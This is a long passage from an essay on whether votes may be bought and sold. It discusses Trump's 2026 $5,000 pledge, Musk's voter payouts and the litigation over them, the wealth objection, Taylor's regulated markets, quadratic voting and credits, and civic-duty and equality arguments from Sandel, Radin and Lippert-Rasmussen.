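In September 2026 Donald Trump told the Republican midterm convention in Dallas, "If the Republicans win, you win with us and you get $5,000." He called the payment the Trump Dividend, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump tries to bribe Americans to vote Republican* (2026). In October he said it would go to all adult citizens if Republicans won both houses of Congress.

The Reuters reporters Sullivan, Stempel and Ahmed put the cost of the $5,000 payments at $1.2 trillion for about 240 million people. Vice President JD Vance suggested using tariff revenue, but the $167 billion collected so far that fiscal year would have covered only about $700 per person. The government would have had to borrow most of the rest, so the average citizen's share of the new public debt would have been nearly as large as the payment.

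John Day, a lawyer in New Mexico, told the Associated Press that the pledge was legal because the money would go to everyone, regardless of whether or how they voted. Sullivan and colleagues cited the Kentucky case in the pledge's favour. Austin Sarat (2026), in *How anti-bribery laws apply to Trump's promise of $5,000 payments*, wrote that the offer seemed to conflict with the federal ban on paying for votes, but that bribery involves offering money to a particular person, and Trump had not made his offer to any single voter or set of voters. The political scientist Kenneth Greene was more troubled, arguing in the Kansas Press Association's *Offering cash for votes is quite common throughout history* (2026) that tying the money to an election result brought it closer to vote buying than an ordinary rebate or subsidy is.

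The pledge passes the test in *Brown v. Hartlage* because it was public, it concerned the use of public power, and Trump's opponents would have received the money too. Greene's objection looks weak at first, because every campaign promise depends on winning. Brown, for example, couldn't cut the commissioners' pay unless he was elected.

But Trump was already president, and his party controlled both houses. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, said he would have a bill ready to pass immediately after the election. Republicans would still control Congress then, whatever the result, because the old Congress would sit until January. They had practical reasons not to act before the election, since the House was due to sit for only one more week and Democrats could block an ordinary bill in the Senate, but these don't explain why a defeat should cancel the payment. The condition makes more sense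 as a reward for electing Republicans than as a statement of what they would be able to do.

Still, nobody could earn the $5,000 by their own vote. A Democrat who wanted the money would get it only if Republicans won, and one ballot would almost certainly not change the result. The pledge was therefore less dangerous than an offer of even $50 for each Republican ballot, although it would have cost the public far more.

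Gioino (2026), in *Trump promised every adult $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress*, reports a survey in which 57% of registered voters doubted that Trump would pay even if his party won. Trump had earlier floated a $5,000 dividend from cuts to government spending and $2,000 cheques from tariffs, and neither arrived. On 3 November Republicans lost both the House and the Senate, so the condition for the payment was not met. We can't tell from the result how many votes the pledge won, since Republicans might have done worse without it.

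### Musk's million-dollar cheques

Elon Musk's payments are harder to classify because they were privately funded and went to selected people. In October 2024 he promised to give $1 million a day until the presidential election to people who signed a petition supporting free speech and the right to bear arms, as Fortune (2024) reported. America PAC, the political group he set up to help elect Trump, ran the petition.

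Only registered voters could win, and the federal ban covers payment for registering, even in the form of a lottery chance. The election-law scholar Richard Hasen called the offer "clearly illegal vote buying", in a post that PolitiFact (2024) cited. Musk could answer that he was paying for signatures, but the offer also gave unregistered people a reason to register, and the law doesn't require registration to be the only thing the money pays for.

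Philadelphia's district attorney, Larry Krasner, sued to stop the giveaway as an illegal lottery. At the hearing, Musk's side said that America PAC picked the winners rather than drawing them at random. The day before the election, the judge let the giveaway continue.

That defence then led voters who had signed the petition to sue Musk for fraud, saying he had made them believe they had a real chance of winning. In June 2026 a federal judge ordered Musk to testify in two proposed class actions (Stempel, *Elon Musk ordered to testify in election lottery cases*, 2026). In August Judge Robert Pitman refused to throw out one of the suits before trial (Raw Story, *Elon Musk faces judge's wrath after $1 million voter payout*, 2026). Musk settled in October on undisclosed terms and denied wrongdoing (NewsRadio WFLA, *Elon Musk Settles Lawsuits Over Voter Giveaways*, 2026). The fraud suits were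 about whether he had misled people who signed, so they did not decide whether he had bought votes.

The link to voting was clearer in Wisconsin, where Musk supported the conservative Brad Schimel, who lost the 2025 election for a seat on the state's supreme court by ten points. Musk offered $100 to people who signed a petition against "activist judges", and announced he would give out two $1 million cheques at a rally open only to people who had voted. The state's attorney general sued, because Wisconsin bans offering anything of value in exchange for voting. Musk deleted the post and reworded the announcement, the state's courts declined to stop him, and he handed over the cheques in Green Bay.

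The original offer did not require a vote for Schimel, so it was closer to paying for turnout than to buying a choice of candidate. But few of his opponents were likely to attend a rally for him, and the offer gave his supporters an extra reason to vote. Brooks discusses a similar case, in which a candidate gives lottery tickets to supporters. The reward is as uncertain as a tax cut, but only supporters can win it, and Brooks thinks this may explain why many people would call it illegal vote buying.

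Wisconsin's bipartisan elections commission found in July 2026 that Musk had probably broken the law (Associated Press, *Elon Musk likely broke the law by promising voters $1 million payouts*, 2026). It referred the matter to a special prosecutor, Tim Gruenke, who declined in August to bring charges because he did not believe he could get a conviction. A campaign group and two voters had also sued Musk, but Judge Marc Hammer dismissed the suit in November (Van Wagtendonk, *Wisconsin Judge Dismisses Election Bribery Lawsuit Against Elon Musk*, 2026). They had argued that Musk harmed the state's democracy, and Hammer ruled, "That is not a concrete enough injury to give rise to standing."

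Hammer's ruling shows one difficulty in enforcing such a ban. Nora's $5 sale did great expected harm to the town, but each neighbour's share was only about $2.50. Few people would sue over that amount, and a court may decide that none of them has suffered enough harm to have the right to sue. Sullivan and colleagues expected anyone who challenged Trump's pledge to face the same obstacle. Enforcement therefore falls to public prosecutors, who may be reluctant to take on a rich defendant or a political ally. PolitiFact predicted in 2024 that if Trump won, he would almost certainly appoint someone who would not bring a case against Musk.

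Brooks's claim that a ban on buying votes is enforceable still holds for simple purchases. Jacoby mentions a case that federal prosecutors won in 2012 against two men in Arkansas who had plotted to pay absentee voters for their votes. The law is much harder to enforce against a buyer who pays people for a signature or for attending a rally, and who can afford to argue about what the money was for.

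## Whether the rich would buy political power

Few people could hand out million-dollar cheques as Musk did. The wealth objection to vote markets starts from the prediction that people like him would buy most of the votes and people like Nora would sell most of them. Freiman says this objection is probably the most common one in the literature.

Debra Satz starts from the idea that citizens in a democracy govern themselves together as equals. In 2010 she predicted that in a vote market the poor would sell much more readily than the rich, and the rich would end up with disproportionate power over everyone else. Satz (2023) adds that vote sales distort the norm of one person, one vote.

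Freiman separates this objection into two complaints. One is unequal representation, meaning election results would reflect what the rich want more than what the poor want. The other, Tobin's, is that the rich would gain unequal control over state coercion.

Vote buying can give one buyer control of a town, and it can leave the sellers unrepresented. These effects usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. If the owner of the town's bus company buys a majority of the votes and then votes for exactly the rents, schools and bus fares that the town's tenants want, the tenants are well represented. But the owner decides how the police and the tax office treat them, and he can change his mind. If the tenants instead sell to a thousand buyers who disagree about everything, no buyer controls the town, but the tenants' wishes no longer count.

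Limiting how many votes one person may buy would help prevent a few rich people from controlling elections, but it would do much less to keep poor people represented. Suppose each resident in the richest quarter of a town bought one vote from a different resident in the poorest quarter. Nobody would cast more than two votes, but the richest quarter would cast half the town's votes and the poorest quarter none.

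### What people will pay and how much they care

Defenders of vote markets can reply that unequal buying is the purpose of the market, because it gives more votes to people who care more. This reply works only if what people will pay shows how much they care, as *Quadratic Voting* (2018), a post on the economics blog The Big Questions, claims it does. In its example, neighbours vote on whether to build a street light, and ideally each would get votes in proportion to what they would pay to influence the result.

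Suppose instead that the town must run a new road past Nora's house or past the bus owner's, and that each would mind it equally. Nora earns $20,000 a year and he earns $2,000,000. An extra dollar matters less to people who already have many, and economists often assume that its value falls in proportion to income. On that assumption, giving up $1 is as hard for Nora as giving up $100 is for him. Two people with equal stakes will then give up the same share of their incomes, so

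offer = share of income × income.

If that share is a tenth, Nora will offer $2,000 and the bus owner $200,000. He would outbid 99 people with Nora's income and feelings pooling their money, because together they could raise only $198,000.

The gap depends on how quickly the value of a dollar falls as income rises. If that value fell only with the square root of income, one offer would be about ten times the other instead of 100 times. The offers would be equal only if a dollar were worth as much to a millionaire as to a cleaner.

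Jeffers makes the same point with Bill Gates, whose views may be no stronger than anyone else's but who could buy enough votes to outweigh tens of thousands of poorer voters. The problem also affects the model in *Democracy Undone*, by Casella and Turban, in which only the voter who cares most on each side buys votes, and each tries to get a majority alone. The model measures how much voters care in money, so in a real town those two buyers would probably be rich.

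Willingness to pay is a sensible guide when the winner compensates the loser. If the bus owner gave Nora $100,000 to put up with the road, both of them would be much happier than if the road went past his house. This doesn't apply to a vote market, because the owner would pay whoever sold him a vote, and they might live miles from either house. If Nora refused to sell, she would get the road and no money.

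### Would the poor be exploited?

Epstein wanted to ban vote sales to protect the public treasury, but he doubted that the poor would be exploited. His doubt has some merit. A buyer who takes public money takes most from the people who pay the most tax, who are mostly not poor. The sellers would also get cash they badly need.

Freiman responds to the worry that a poor voter could not afford to turn down a buyer's offer. He thinks votes would be too cheap for this to happen often, especially in national elections, and that the state could cap the price if it did.

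But a low price is not very reassuring. In the earlier example of a measure that would cost each resident $1,000, Nora sold her vote for $5 because she thought it was worth only $2.50 to her. She wasn't desperate, and a price cap would have helped the buyer. The bus owner could have reasoned the same way, but he would be unlikely to fill in a form for $5. The poor would therefore do most of the selling even if nobody made them an irresistible offer.

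### Freiman's comparison with campaign finance

Freiman's main reply is that the rich already have more political power than the poor in democracies without vote markets. He quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who wrote that people with greater wealth "usually control political life" and pass laws that suit them. If unequal power makes a political system illegitimate, existing democracies are illegitimate too.

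Satz and Rawls would answer that the state should reduce this inequality by redistributing income and regulating campaign money. Freiman thinks this helps his case, because redistribution leaves the rich with less money for buying votes as well as for television advertisements, and a limit on political spending can apply to both. If these measures work without a vote market, he sees little reason to expect them to work less well with one.

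He even suggests that limits on vote buying might work better than limits on campaign finance. The economist Mancur Olson argued that special interests get their way more easily on complicated matters than on simple ones. American campaign finance law is complicated and has exempted some groups from its limits on contributions and spending. A cap on how many votes anyone may buy is easy to understand. The state also runs the elections, so it could refuse to count votes bought beyond the cap.

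The rule would be simple but hard to enforce, since a rich buyer could use other people to buy votes for him. Donors use similar methods to get around campaign finance law, which is one reason the law has become complicated.

Archer and Wilson make three replies in *Against Vote Markets* (2014). The first is that the ban on vote sales may be one of the rules that keep inequality down. They imagine Charlton, who wants to abolish gun controls and says that violent crime won't rise because existing regulations already reduce it. But gun controls are a central part of those regulations. Freiman likewise can't assume that the existing rules would work as well without the ban on vote sales. This criticism is fair, but it only removes his reason for expecting a market to do as well and doesn't prove that it would do worse.

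Their second reply is that regulation can equalise people's ability to buy influence more easily than their reasons to sell it. The state can limit the influence of party donors by paying for campaigns out of taxes, as Rawls suggested. Suppose it also gave every citizen $50 to spend on votes. Sellers could keep what they were paid. On the earlier assumption, $50 would be worth as much to Nora as $5,000 would to the bus owner, so she would still have a much stronger reason to sell than he would.

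Archer and Wilson argue that some inequalities are easier to justify than others. Rich people can influence what others think by owning newspapers, but the state could not stop this completely without damaging freedom of speech. They know of no comparable value that requires a vote market. So of two countries with the same degree of political inequality, they think the one with a vote market would be less legitimate.

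Freiman would presumably say that the freedom to sell one's vote is such a value. That is hard to accept, because a ban on selling votes leaves voters free to vote for anyone, while a ban on privately owned newspapers would silence many people.

Vote markets also can't be justified by saying that the rich would dominate politics anyway. Archer and two other philosophers later argued that domination by the rich can be a matter of degree, so a market could make it worse. A country that had reduced the other advantages of wealth would have more to lose by allowing votes to be sold.

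### Taylor's rules

Lippert-Rasmussen notes that several writers sympathetic to vote markets accept them only with careful regulation. Taylor proposes the most detailed rules, although he rejects many of the usual arguments for vote markets. He argues that the wealth objection defeats only unrestricted markets. Archer, Engelen and Ivanković (2017) describe his proposal and argue against it in *Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth*.

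Taylor's first rule ties the price of a vote to the seller's wealth, so that the offer tempts everyone about equally. In his example, each vote costs 0.01% of what a typical member of the seller's class owns. But then rich buyers would simply buy the cheap votes of the poor. The second rule therefore makes buyers purchase votes in packages that match the make-up of society. His imaginary society has 100 people:

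| Class | Number of people | Typical wealth | Price of one vote | Votes in a package | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30 | $10,000 | $1 | 3 | $3 |
| Middle | 60 | $500,000 | $50 | 6 | $300 |
| Rich | 10 | $100,000,000 | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 |
| Total | 100 | | | 10 | $10,303 |

This deals with the fear that only the poor would sell, but the rich would still do most of the buying. Poor voters might agree not to sell, but each would be tempted to break the agreement before the others did. So Taylor adds a third rule requiring at least two buyers with equal budgets to compete. If both offer the same money, a poor voter who wants to sell can choose the buyer whose policies she prefers, so the buyers have to appeal to her on something other than price.

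Archer and colleagues point out that the first rule pays a rich seller $10,000, a typical poor person's entire wealth. A market meant to stop wealth from turning into power would therefore give the rich more money. A package also costs more than a typical poor person owns, but one rich buyer could get five for $51,515, about 0.05% of his wealth. With his own vote, he would have 51 of the 100 votes.

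Equal budgets are meant to stop this, but somebody has to provide the money. If all 90 poor and middle-class people gave half their wealth to one party, they would raise about $15 million. A single rich donor could match that with about 15% of his fortune. (Archer and colleagues put the sum at $151.5 million, ten times too high, so their case is stronger than they say.)

Competition also doesn't ensure that anyone bids on behalf of the poor. Archer and colleagues imagine three parties. The Conservatives and Liberals represent competing interests of the rich and have equal budgets, while the Socialists represent the poor and have almost no money. This market has two buyers with equal budgets, as Taylor requires, but a poor voter who needs the money can sell only to a party that opposes her interests. If the state required every party to match the others' budgets, the Socialists couldn't stand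 for election without rich donors.

### Why a safe market has little left to offer

Archer and colleagues accept that further rules could fix this. The state could limit donations or party budgets, allow only parties to buy votes, or pay for the purchases itself. Their main claim is that each rule needed to make the market safe also removes some of the benefits Freiman promised.

A fixed price shows little about how strongly a seller feels, only whether she values her vote at more or less than that price. Ordinary elections already provide similar information, because people who don't care much often stay home. And if only parties may buy votes, a citizen who cares intensely can't buy any.

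The parties wouldn't gain much either. When every buyer offers the same money, voters sell to the party they already prefer, so the parties pay for support they would have had for nothing. A party might also pick up some voters who would otherwise have stayed at home, but so would its rivals. The claimed gain in liberty is doubtful too if taxpayers provide the money, since they have no choice about paying.

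Sellers would still receive cash, but a government could give people money without letting them sell their votes. Archer and colleagues conclude that no vote market can both avoid domination by the rich and deliver its supposed benefits. They examined only one proposal in detail, so they did not prove this general claim. They recognise that other designs are possible, but say that the burden is on defenders to produce a better one.

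Limiting the influence of wealth in a vote market is likely to be difficult without also limiting the influence of strong feelings. People who bid more get more votes, and their bids depend on both how strongly they feel and how much money they have. A rule that weakens the link between bids and votes therefore weakens both influences. The solution is to give everyone the same amount of money to bid with and make sure they can't spend it on anything else.

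### Voting with credits

Vote credits are based on this idea, and Jeffers describes several versions. With storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, a voter can abstain on one question and save the vote for a later one. With ordinary vote credits, voters might get ten points for a ten-question ballot and could put one on each question or all ten on a single question.

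In quadratic voting, the cost in credits is the square of the number of votes, so n votes on one question cost n² credits. A second vote costs three credits more than the first, and a third costs five more. With 100 credits, a voter has these choices:

| Questions the voter spreads 100 credits over | Votes on each question if each costs one credit | Votes on each question under quadratic voting |
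|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 |
| 25 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

A voter can still concentrate on one question, but must give up a lot of influence elsewhere to do it.

Quadratic voting began as a scheme for buying votes with real money, of the kind that Goeree and Zhang tested in a laboratory. The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl defended it in *Voting Squared* (2015), at a time when they had also founded a company, Collective Decision Engines, to sell the system. The reason for the square is easiest to see in the money version. Suppose winning is worth v dollars to a voter, and each extra vote adds p to the chance of winning. An extra vote is then worth pv. The cost of n votes is n², so one more vote costs about 2n. The voter keeps buying until the two are equal:

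2n = pv, so n = pv/2.

The number of votes a voter buys is therefore proportional to v, the amount winning is worth to her. If winning is worth $2,000 and each vote adds 0.1 percentage points to her chance of winning, she buys one vote. If it is worth $4,000, she buys two. Lalley and Weyl explain in *Quadratic voting* that only a squared cost has this property. At a flat price per vote, she would usually do best to buy either no votes or as many as it took to win. If the cost rose with the cube of the number of votes, someone who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many.

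But v is still an amount of money. In the dispute about the road, keeping it away was worth $2,000 to Nora and $200,000 to the bus owner, though they cared equally. She buys one vote for $1 and he buys 100 for $10,000, so squared prices still leave him with more influence than her. They do make his votes expensive, and the authority would share his $10,000 among the residents, but that comes to ten cents each in a town of 100,001.

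Lalley and Weyl's later version uses "voice credits" instead of dollars. If Nora and the bus owner each have 100 credits, neither can cast more than ten votes about the road. Jeffers concludes that credits avoid the wealth objection, because the poor cannot exchange political influence for cash and the rich cannot buy more of it. This holds only if the law still forbids paying people to spend their credits in a particular way.

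Credits also can't do everything a price was meant to do. They show which questions matter most to one voter, but not whether she cares more than her neighbour. A man who would lose his home if any of several votes went against him has the same 100 credits as someone who finds all of politics mildly interesting. And credits only help when the ballot has several questions. In Freiman's example, 49.99% of voters would emigrate if candidate A won, and the rest hardly care. If that election were the only item on the ballot, voters would have nothing else to save credits for, so everyone might as well spend all of them, and A would win just as under majority rule.

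### Voters with a stake and voters without one

Jeffers raises a different objection that would apply even if everyone had the same income. When people can move their votes to the questions that affect them most, the outcome of each question depends more on those with a stake in it and less on everyone else. Jeffers counts strong ideological commitments as a stake, along with money, family and health.

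The example is a tax on electronic cigarettes that would pay for health programmes. Smokers, tobacco companies and doctors on cancer wards know a lot about the subject, but each group looks at a narrow part of it. Most other voters know less, but they can weigh the revenue, the nuisance of the vapour and a friend's success in giving up tobacco. In an ordinary referendum, they could vote on the tax without giving up influence on other questions, but with credits they would have to take points away from a question that matters more to them, so many wouldn't vote on the tax.

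Suppose 100 voters each have ten credits to spread over ten questions. Ten smokers and sellers put all their credits against the tax, and the other 90 voters each put one credit in favour. The tax would pass by 90 votes to 10 in an ordinary referendum, but here it fails by 100 credits to 90.

Jeffers thinks impartial voters play three useful roles that credits would weaken. They support measures such as limits on pollution, which cost a few people a lot and help everyone a little. They can also speak for people who have no vote, including children, prisoners, foreigners and future generations. Finally, they restrain the people who draft the laws. A health lobby that needs the support of non-smokers with no strong views has to propose a moderate tobacco tax, but it could propose a punishing one if it needed only its own enthusiasts.

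Each of these points has replies, some of which Jeffers mentions. Animals can't vote, but they have passionate defenders who would spend many credits on them. Prisoners and immigrants usually have fewer such defenders. Impartial voters may know too little to help much, although Jeffers cites a study suggesting that uninformed people change their minds more readily than misinformed ones when they see a correction.

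Jeffers's example also gives every credit the same weight, and quadratic voting would change the result. Each of the ten opponents could buy only three votes, using nine credits, so there would be 30 votes against the tax. The 90 supporters could still cast 90 votes with one credit each. The tax would fail only if more than two-thirds of the supporters spent nothing on it. Because the first vote on any question takes only one credit, quadratic voting gives people without a strong interest a good reason to keep voting on everything, which answers much of Jeffers's objection.

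Nobody yet knows how large the effect would be in a real election, because the Californian test of vote credits that Casella and Macé describe was only a survey. Jeffers expects credits to work best on questions where everyone affected can vote, the interested groups are about equally strong, and the winners can't shift the burden onto people who aren't following the issue.

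## Civic duty and decisions made together

If everyone in Nora's town had the same income and savings, the wealth objection would no longer apply, but several philosophers would still oppose a vote market. Some think voting is a public duty that money degrades. Others think selling a vote is unfair to the people who have to obey the result.

### Juries, soldiers and ballots

Sandel (1998), in *What Money Can't Buy*, distinguishes two objections to markets. The first is that people may agree to a sale only because they are poor, and a fairer distribution of wealth would remove this objection. The second, which Sandel calls corruption, is that buying and selling some things degrades them, whoever the buyers and sellers are. Some people object to prostitution on this ground, and would still object if every prostitute were wealthy and liked the work.

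Sandel's argument against selling votes appeals to an ideal of citizenship in which being free means sharing in self-government. Citizens can do this well, he argues, only if they feel some obligation to one another and will sometimes put the common good ahead of their own interests. He concedes that if elections merely added up what people want, as a rival view holds, there would be no good reason to ban the sale of votes. So his argument will persuade only people who already accept something like his ideal.

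In a later book with the same title, in a passage Freiman quotes, Sandel compares voting with jury service. A citizen called for jury duty may not hire a substitute. Sandel thinks jury service and voting are both public responsibilities, and that "to outsource them is to demean them". The essay *The moral limits of markets* (2012) calls this the best argument against a market in votes, and adds that it may also be a reason to limit what rich donors give to candidates.

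The jury comparison fits a transferable ballot, where Tom takes Nora's place, better than it fits paid performance. A critic could reply that jurors have to serve, while voters in most countries may stay at home, and that if Nora may ignore the responsibility altogether, she should also be allowed to pass it on. But being free to give up a position doesn't imply being free to sell it. A town councillor can resign her seat whenever she likes, but it would be a crime to auction it.

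Sandel's argument also has an implication that many opponents of vote markets would dislike. During the American Civil War, the Union's 1863 draft let a conscript hire a substitute or pay the government a flat $300, about a year's wages for a labourer. Sandel suggests that if buying one's way out of that duty was wrong, a professional army is open to a similar objection, because citizens pay others to fight for them.

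Someone can reject that conclusion and still object to vote sales. The state pays soldiers to carry out public decisions and jurors for their time, whereas Tom pays Nora to do what he wants. A trustee's fee differs from a bribe in the same way, so a civic duty can be compatible with public pay but not with private pay.

Debra Satz emphasises how citizens reach decisions. In 2010, in another passage that Freiman quotes, she described votes as "acts of political co-deliberation", which citizens perform after working out together what would serve the common good. On this view, a market treats them as consumers instead. More recently, Satz has written that people who sell their votes exchange an asset they "do not fully own as individuals". Suppose three flatmates each have a key to the front door. Each owns her key, but she can't sell it to a stranger without asking the others, because it opens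 a flat that all three share. The analogy shows how a vote can be Nora's without being hers to sell. It also suggests that the others could permit the sale.

The law professor Margaret Jane Radin uses the term "market-inalienable" for things that people may have but may not sell. She opposes vote selling because voting rights involve "moral or political duties related to a community's normative life". But she doesn't want to treat votes as one of a few protected exceptions to the market. According to *Markets and Justice* (Chapman and Pennock, 1989), she worries that this would imply the market should govern everything else. She thinks many transactions are only partly commercial. A house has a price, for example, but it is also someone's home, and this can justify limits on what a landlord or lender may do.

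Radin's position conflicts with the rule in Brennan and Jaworski's *Markets without Limits* that people may do for money whatever they may do for free. But the rule does not support a market in transferable ballots, because Nora may not give Tom her ballot even as a gift (leaving aside proxies, who are supposed to vote as the absent voter wishes). It supports only paid performance, in which Nora votes as a buyer asks, since she may do that for a friend without pay.

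### Screening votes for the common good

Freiman accepts that the civic argument may describe how people ought to vote, but he denies that it is a good basis for law. If the state required citizens to deliberate together before voting, it would have to take the vote away from those who hadn't. If it required them to vote for the common good, a farmer who voted for a subsidy because he wanted the money would be breaking the law. Even well-meaning voters could fail this requirement, because judging the common good takes a great deal of knowledge. To assess a plan to invest public pensions in private markets, for instance, a voter needs some idea of how those markets will perform. Freiman thinks an exam on such matters would disqualify many citizens, perhaps most.

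The natural reply is that voter exams and prosecutions for selfish voting would be intrusive and humiliating, while a ban on vote sales is neither. Freiman therefore considers a revised principle that the state may stop people from using a vote in a way that probably won't serve the common good, provided it can do so without excessive intrusion or stigma and without violating basic rights.

Freiman's counterexample is what he calls republican screening. Officials decide which candidates and ballot measures meet some standard of the common good, publish the list before the election, and don't count votes for anything else. This involves no police questioning or voter exams. Freiman expects many democrats to be at least uneasy about screening. If they reject it, he argues, they must also reject the principle that allows it, and can't use that principle against vote sales. Someone might answer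 that screening stigmatises the supporters of excluded candidates. Freiman replies that a ban on sales, if it rests on the civic argument, also marks some people's use of their votes as unworthy.

This defeats the revised principle, but opponents of vote markets don't need it. They could argue instead that nobody should be allowed to take private payment for using a public power. The law already applies this rule to legislators. A legislator may vote for a foolish bill, or for a tax cut that will benefit her own family, and the clerk will count her vote. If she takes $50,000 from a company for the same vote, she has committed a crime. We can have this law without having officials screen bills for the common good. Likewise, courts can enforce a ban on vote sales without judging which candidates are good, and voters can still choose any of them.

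Freiman could ask why voting for payment is worse than voting selfishly. If Nora votes for $50 from Tom and her neighbour votes for a $50 tax cut, both have put private gain first. The civic argument on its own has no good answer. Sandel himself thinks the two votes are equally disreputable, and says in his lectures that he is asking which sales are morally objectionable, not which the law should prohibit. A ban on sales alone can be defended against Freiman's objection, but only on practical grounds. In a vote market, one buyer could gain control of a town for very little money, and, as Brooks argues, the state can enforce a ban on vote buying but not a ban on promises of tax cuts. Without these practical reasons, the civic argument would show that Nora had behaved badly but give the state little reason to punish her.

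### The camping trip

Lippert-Rasmussen looks for a less demanding objection, one that lets voters be as selfish as they like. He finds it in the story of three campers stuck in the wilderness for the summer, who vote on which tools to make. Seller and Upright prefer fishing rods, but Buyer pays Seller a small sum to vote for bows and arrows. Seller would rather have bows and the money than rods without it, so bows win, and the winners can enforce the result with the camp's only gun.

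Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that Upright need not accept the result even if the usual objections to vote selling don't apply. Seller may be the richest of the three and Buyer the poorest, Seller may understand exactly what he is doing, and Buyer may sincerely believe that hunting would be better for everyone.

He explains this by distinguishing how a voter ranks the decisions the group might take from how he ranks the actions he himself might take. The group is deciding between rods and bows, while Seller can vote for rods unpaid, vote for bows unpaid, or vote for bows and collect the money. Seller ranks rods first among the decisions but voting for bows with payment first among the actions, and he votes according to the second ranking.

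Lippert-Rasmussen gives a larger example from Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. All voters faced the same choice between leaving and staying, but their personal options differed. One might have a sunny walk to the polling station and another a walk through torrential rain. If votes had been for sale, a voter named Sarah might have wanted Britain to stay and still have preferred, of all her options, to vote leave for £100. Nobody could then have learned from her ballot what she thought Britain should do.

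The campers were supposed to settle a disagreement about tools. Seller's private payment was never part of that disagreement, so his vote did nothing to resolve it. Lippert-Rasmussen also thinks that Buyer failed to take Seller's opinion seriously. He compares two ways of responding to a colleague who is angry about a broken promise. You can note that she will be less willing to do you favours, or recognise that she has a point and apologise. Buyer responded to Seller's preference for rods only in the first way, treating it as an obstacle he could pay to remove. Upright has the strongest complaint, because the others expect him to obey a decision after treating an equal say in it as a way to make money.

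The distinction also helps with a case that Sandel thought fell between bribery and ordinary politics. In the 1990s, casino promoters in Washington State sponsored a ballot measure that would have allowed casino gambling and paid a tenth of the profits to people who voted in the election. Voters on both sides would have received the money, but only if the measure passed. A citizen who voted yes out of greed would therefore have been giving an honest opinion about which result she wanted. Similarly, a farmer who votes for a promised subsidy isn't selling his vote, because the subsidy is part of the result he is voting for.

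### Equals in what respect?

Lippert-Rasmussen connects the camping case to Niko Kolodny's account of why democracy matters. Kolodny thinks people have reason to avoid relations in which some are socially superior to others, even when the superiors treat the others well. Because political decisions ultimately rest on force, an equal opportunity to influence them is an important part of living as equals. This explains why something would be missing under a dictator who governed better than the voters could.

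Equal opportunity doesn't obviously rule out a vote market, though, since everyone might have the same money and the same chance to buy and sell. Kolodny calls even this kind of market "inappropriate" but suggests that the objection may rest on something other than social equality. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks social equality can explain the objection, because citizens should treat each other as equals specifically as people with views about what to decide together.

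In his view, it isn't enough that nobody treats anyone else as inferior. He imagines two people who are unsure whether all human beings have equal worth. Each avoids treating the other as inferior, in case they are equals, but neither is willing to affirm that they are. People who trade votes on equal terms are in a similar position. They don't claim that their own opinions count for more, but they also don't treat one another's opinions as entitled to equal weight.

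The argument rests on the judgement that Upright has been treated unfairly, and Lippert-Rasmussen admits that he has little to say to someone who doesn't share it. The unfairness is also easier to see in a small camp, where Seller's vote decides what Upright will eat all summer, than among 100,001 voters, where one sale would almost certainly change nothing. But Lippert-Rasmussen is arguing against a legal market, and he allows that a poor person who sells a vote to buy food may do nothing wrong.

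### Admiration, equal chances and consent

Seller might have voted for bows without being paid, because he admired Buyer and wanted his approval. That vote would also go against what Seller thought the camp should do, yet hardly anyone would make it a crime. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that it may be just as bad as a paid vote. He replies that a ban on voting for approval would be intrusive and almost impossible to enforce, and that a legal market would probably distort more results than the desire for approval does. He adds that if the state could enforce such a ban fairly and at no cost, he doesn't see why it shouldn't impose a small fine. That is consistent, but few people would agree with him, and it shows that his case for banning vote sales depends heavily on enforcement, as the civic argument does.

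Another objection is that Upright could have bid for Seller's vote too. If he had as much money as Buyer and the same chance to use it, it is harder to see how the result was unfair to him. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that the campers would still have failed to treat each other as equals with views about what to do. But a coin toss would ignore everyone's views, and it would still be a fair way for three friends to choose between rods and bows. Perhaps the difference is that the friends would have to agree to toss the coin, whereas Upright never agreed to an auction.

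The most serious challenge is that all three might have consented at the start to vote buying. Lippert-Rasmussen grants that this challenge looks powerful if everyone understood what they were agreeing to, but he asks how the group reached that agreement. If votes were already for sale when it decided to allow sales, a dissenter could reasonably refuse to accept the outcome. If they weren't, the market's authority depends on a decision made without a market. A ban doesn't depend on a market in this way, because a group can forbid vote buying by an ordinary vote, and its members must accept the ban even if some of them wanted a market.

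This reply shows that ordinary voting comes first, but not that a town could never use an ordinary vote to set up a market. Majorities often hand decisions to unelected people, such as judges and central bankers, and citizens who voted against the arrangement still have to accept it. Lippert-Rasmussen would have to explain why handing decisions to vote buyers is different. He could say that judges must give reasons and apply the law to everyone, while a buyer doesn't have to explain decisions to anyone.

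### Sellers who don't mind or already agree

The objection applies to people who vote against their own view of what the group should do, and not every seller does. If Seller already prefers bows and takes Buyer's money anyway, his vote matches his opinion, even if the money is his only reason for casting it. Lippert-Rasmussen calls such cases interesting and sets them aside. He also says that his objection is compatible with paying people to vote, so it can't justify the American law that makes it a crime to give Nora ten dollars to vote for whomever she likes. The objection would apply only weakly if all buyers offered the same price, since voters would then mostly sell to the party they already preferred.

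The objection also doesn't apply to a seller who likes fish and meat equally, because his vote can't clash with his views. Without his vote the camp is tied, and if he tossed a coin, Upright would have an even chance of getting rods. When Buyer pays Seller, Upright loses that chance. Upright can reasonably complain that his opinion and Buyer's were supposed to count equally, and that Buyer's money broke the tie. This complaint is about Buyer's extra influence, not about a clash between Seller's vote and his views, so Lippert-Rasmussen's account needs some addition to cover it.

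This gap matters less for Freiman's main example of a bare majority with weak preferences. Those voters do slightly prefer candidate A, so anyone who sold a vote to B's side would be voting against their own opinion. A law that let only indifferent people sell would not help either, because people with weak preferences would claim to be indifferent.

Vote trading raises a harder problem. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines another camping trip, on which Gourmet cares about dinner and Sociable hates collecting firewood alone. Each gives the other his vote on the question he cares less about. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks this is acceptable because Gourmet casts both dinner votes according to his view of what the camp should eat. But someone who buys a transferable ballot for cash also casts both votes according to his own view, so the difference must be what the seller receives. Sociable gets more say over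 another shared decision, while someone who sells for cash gets money to spend on himself. Lippert-Rasmussen also accepts a scheme, much like vote credits, in which campers bid for decisions from equal funds that they can't spend on anything else. This confirms that he objects to private gain, not to money or unequal votes as such.

### Paying someone not to listen

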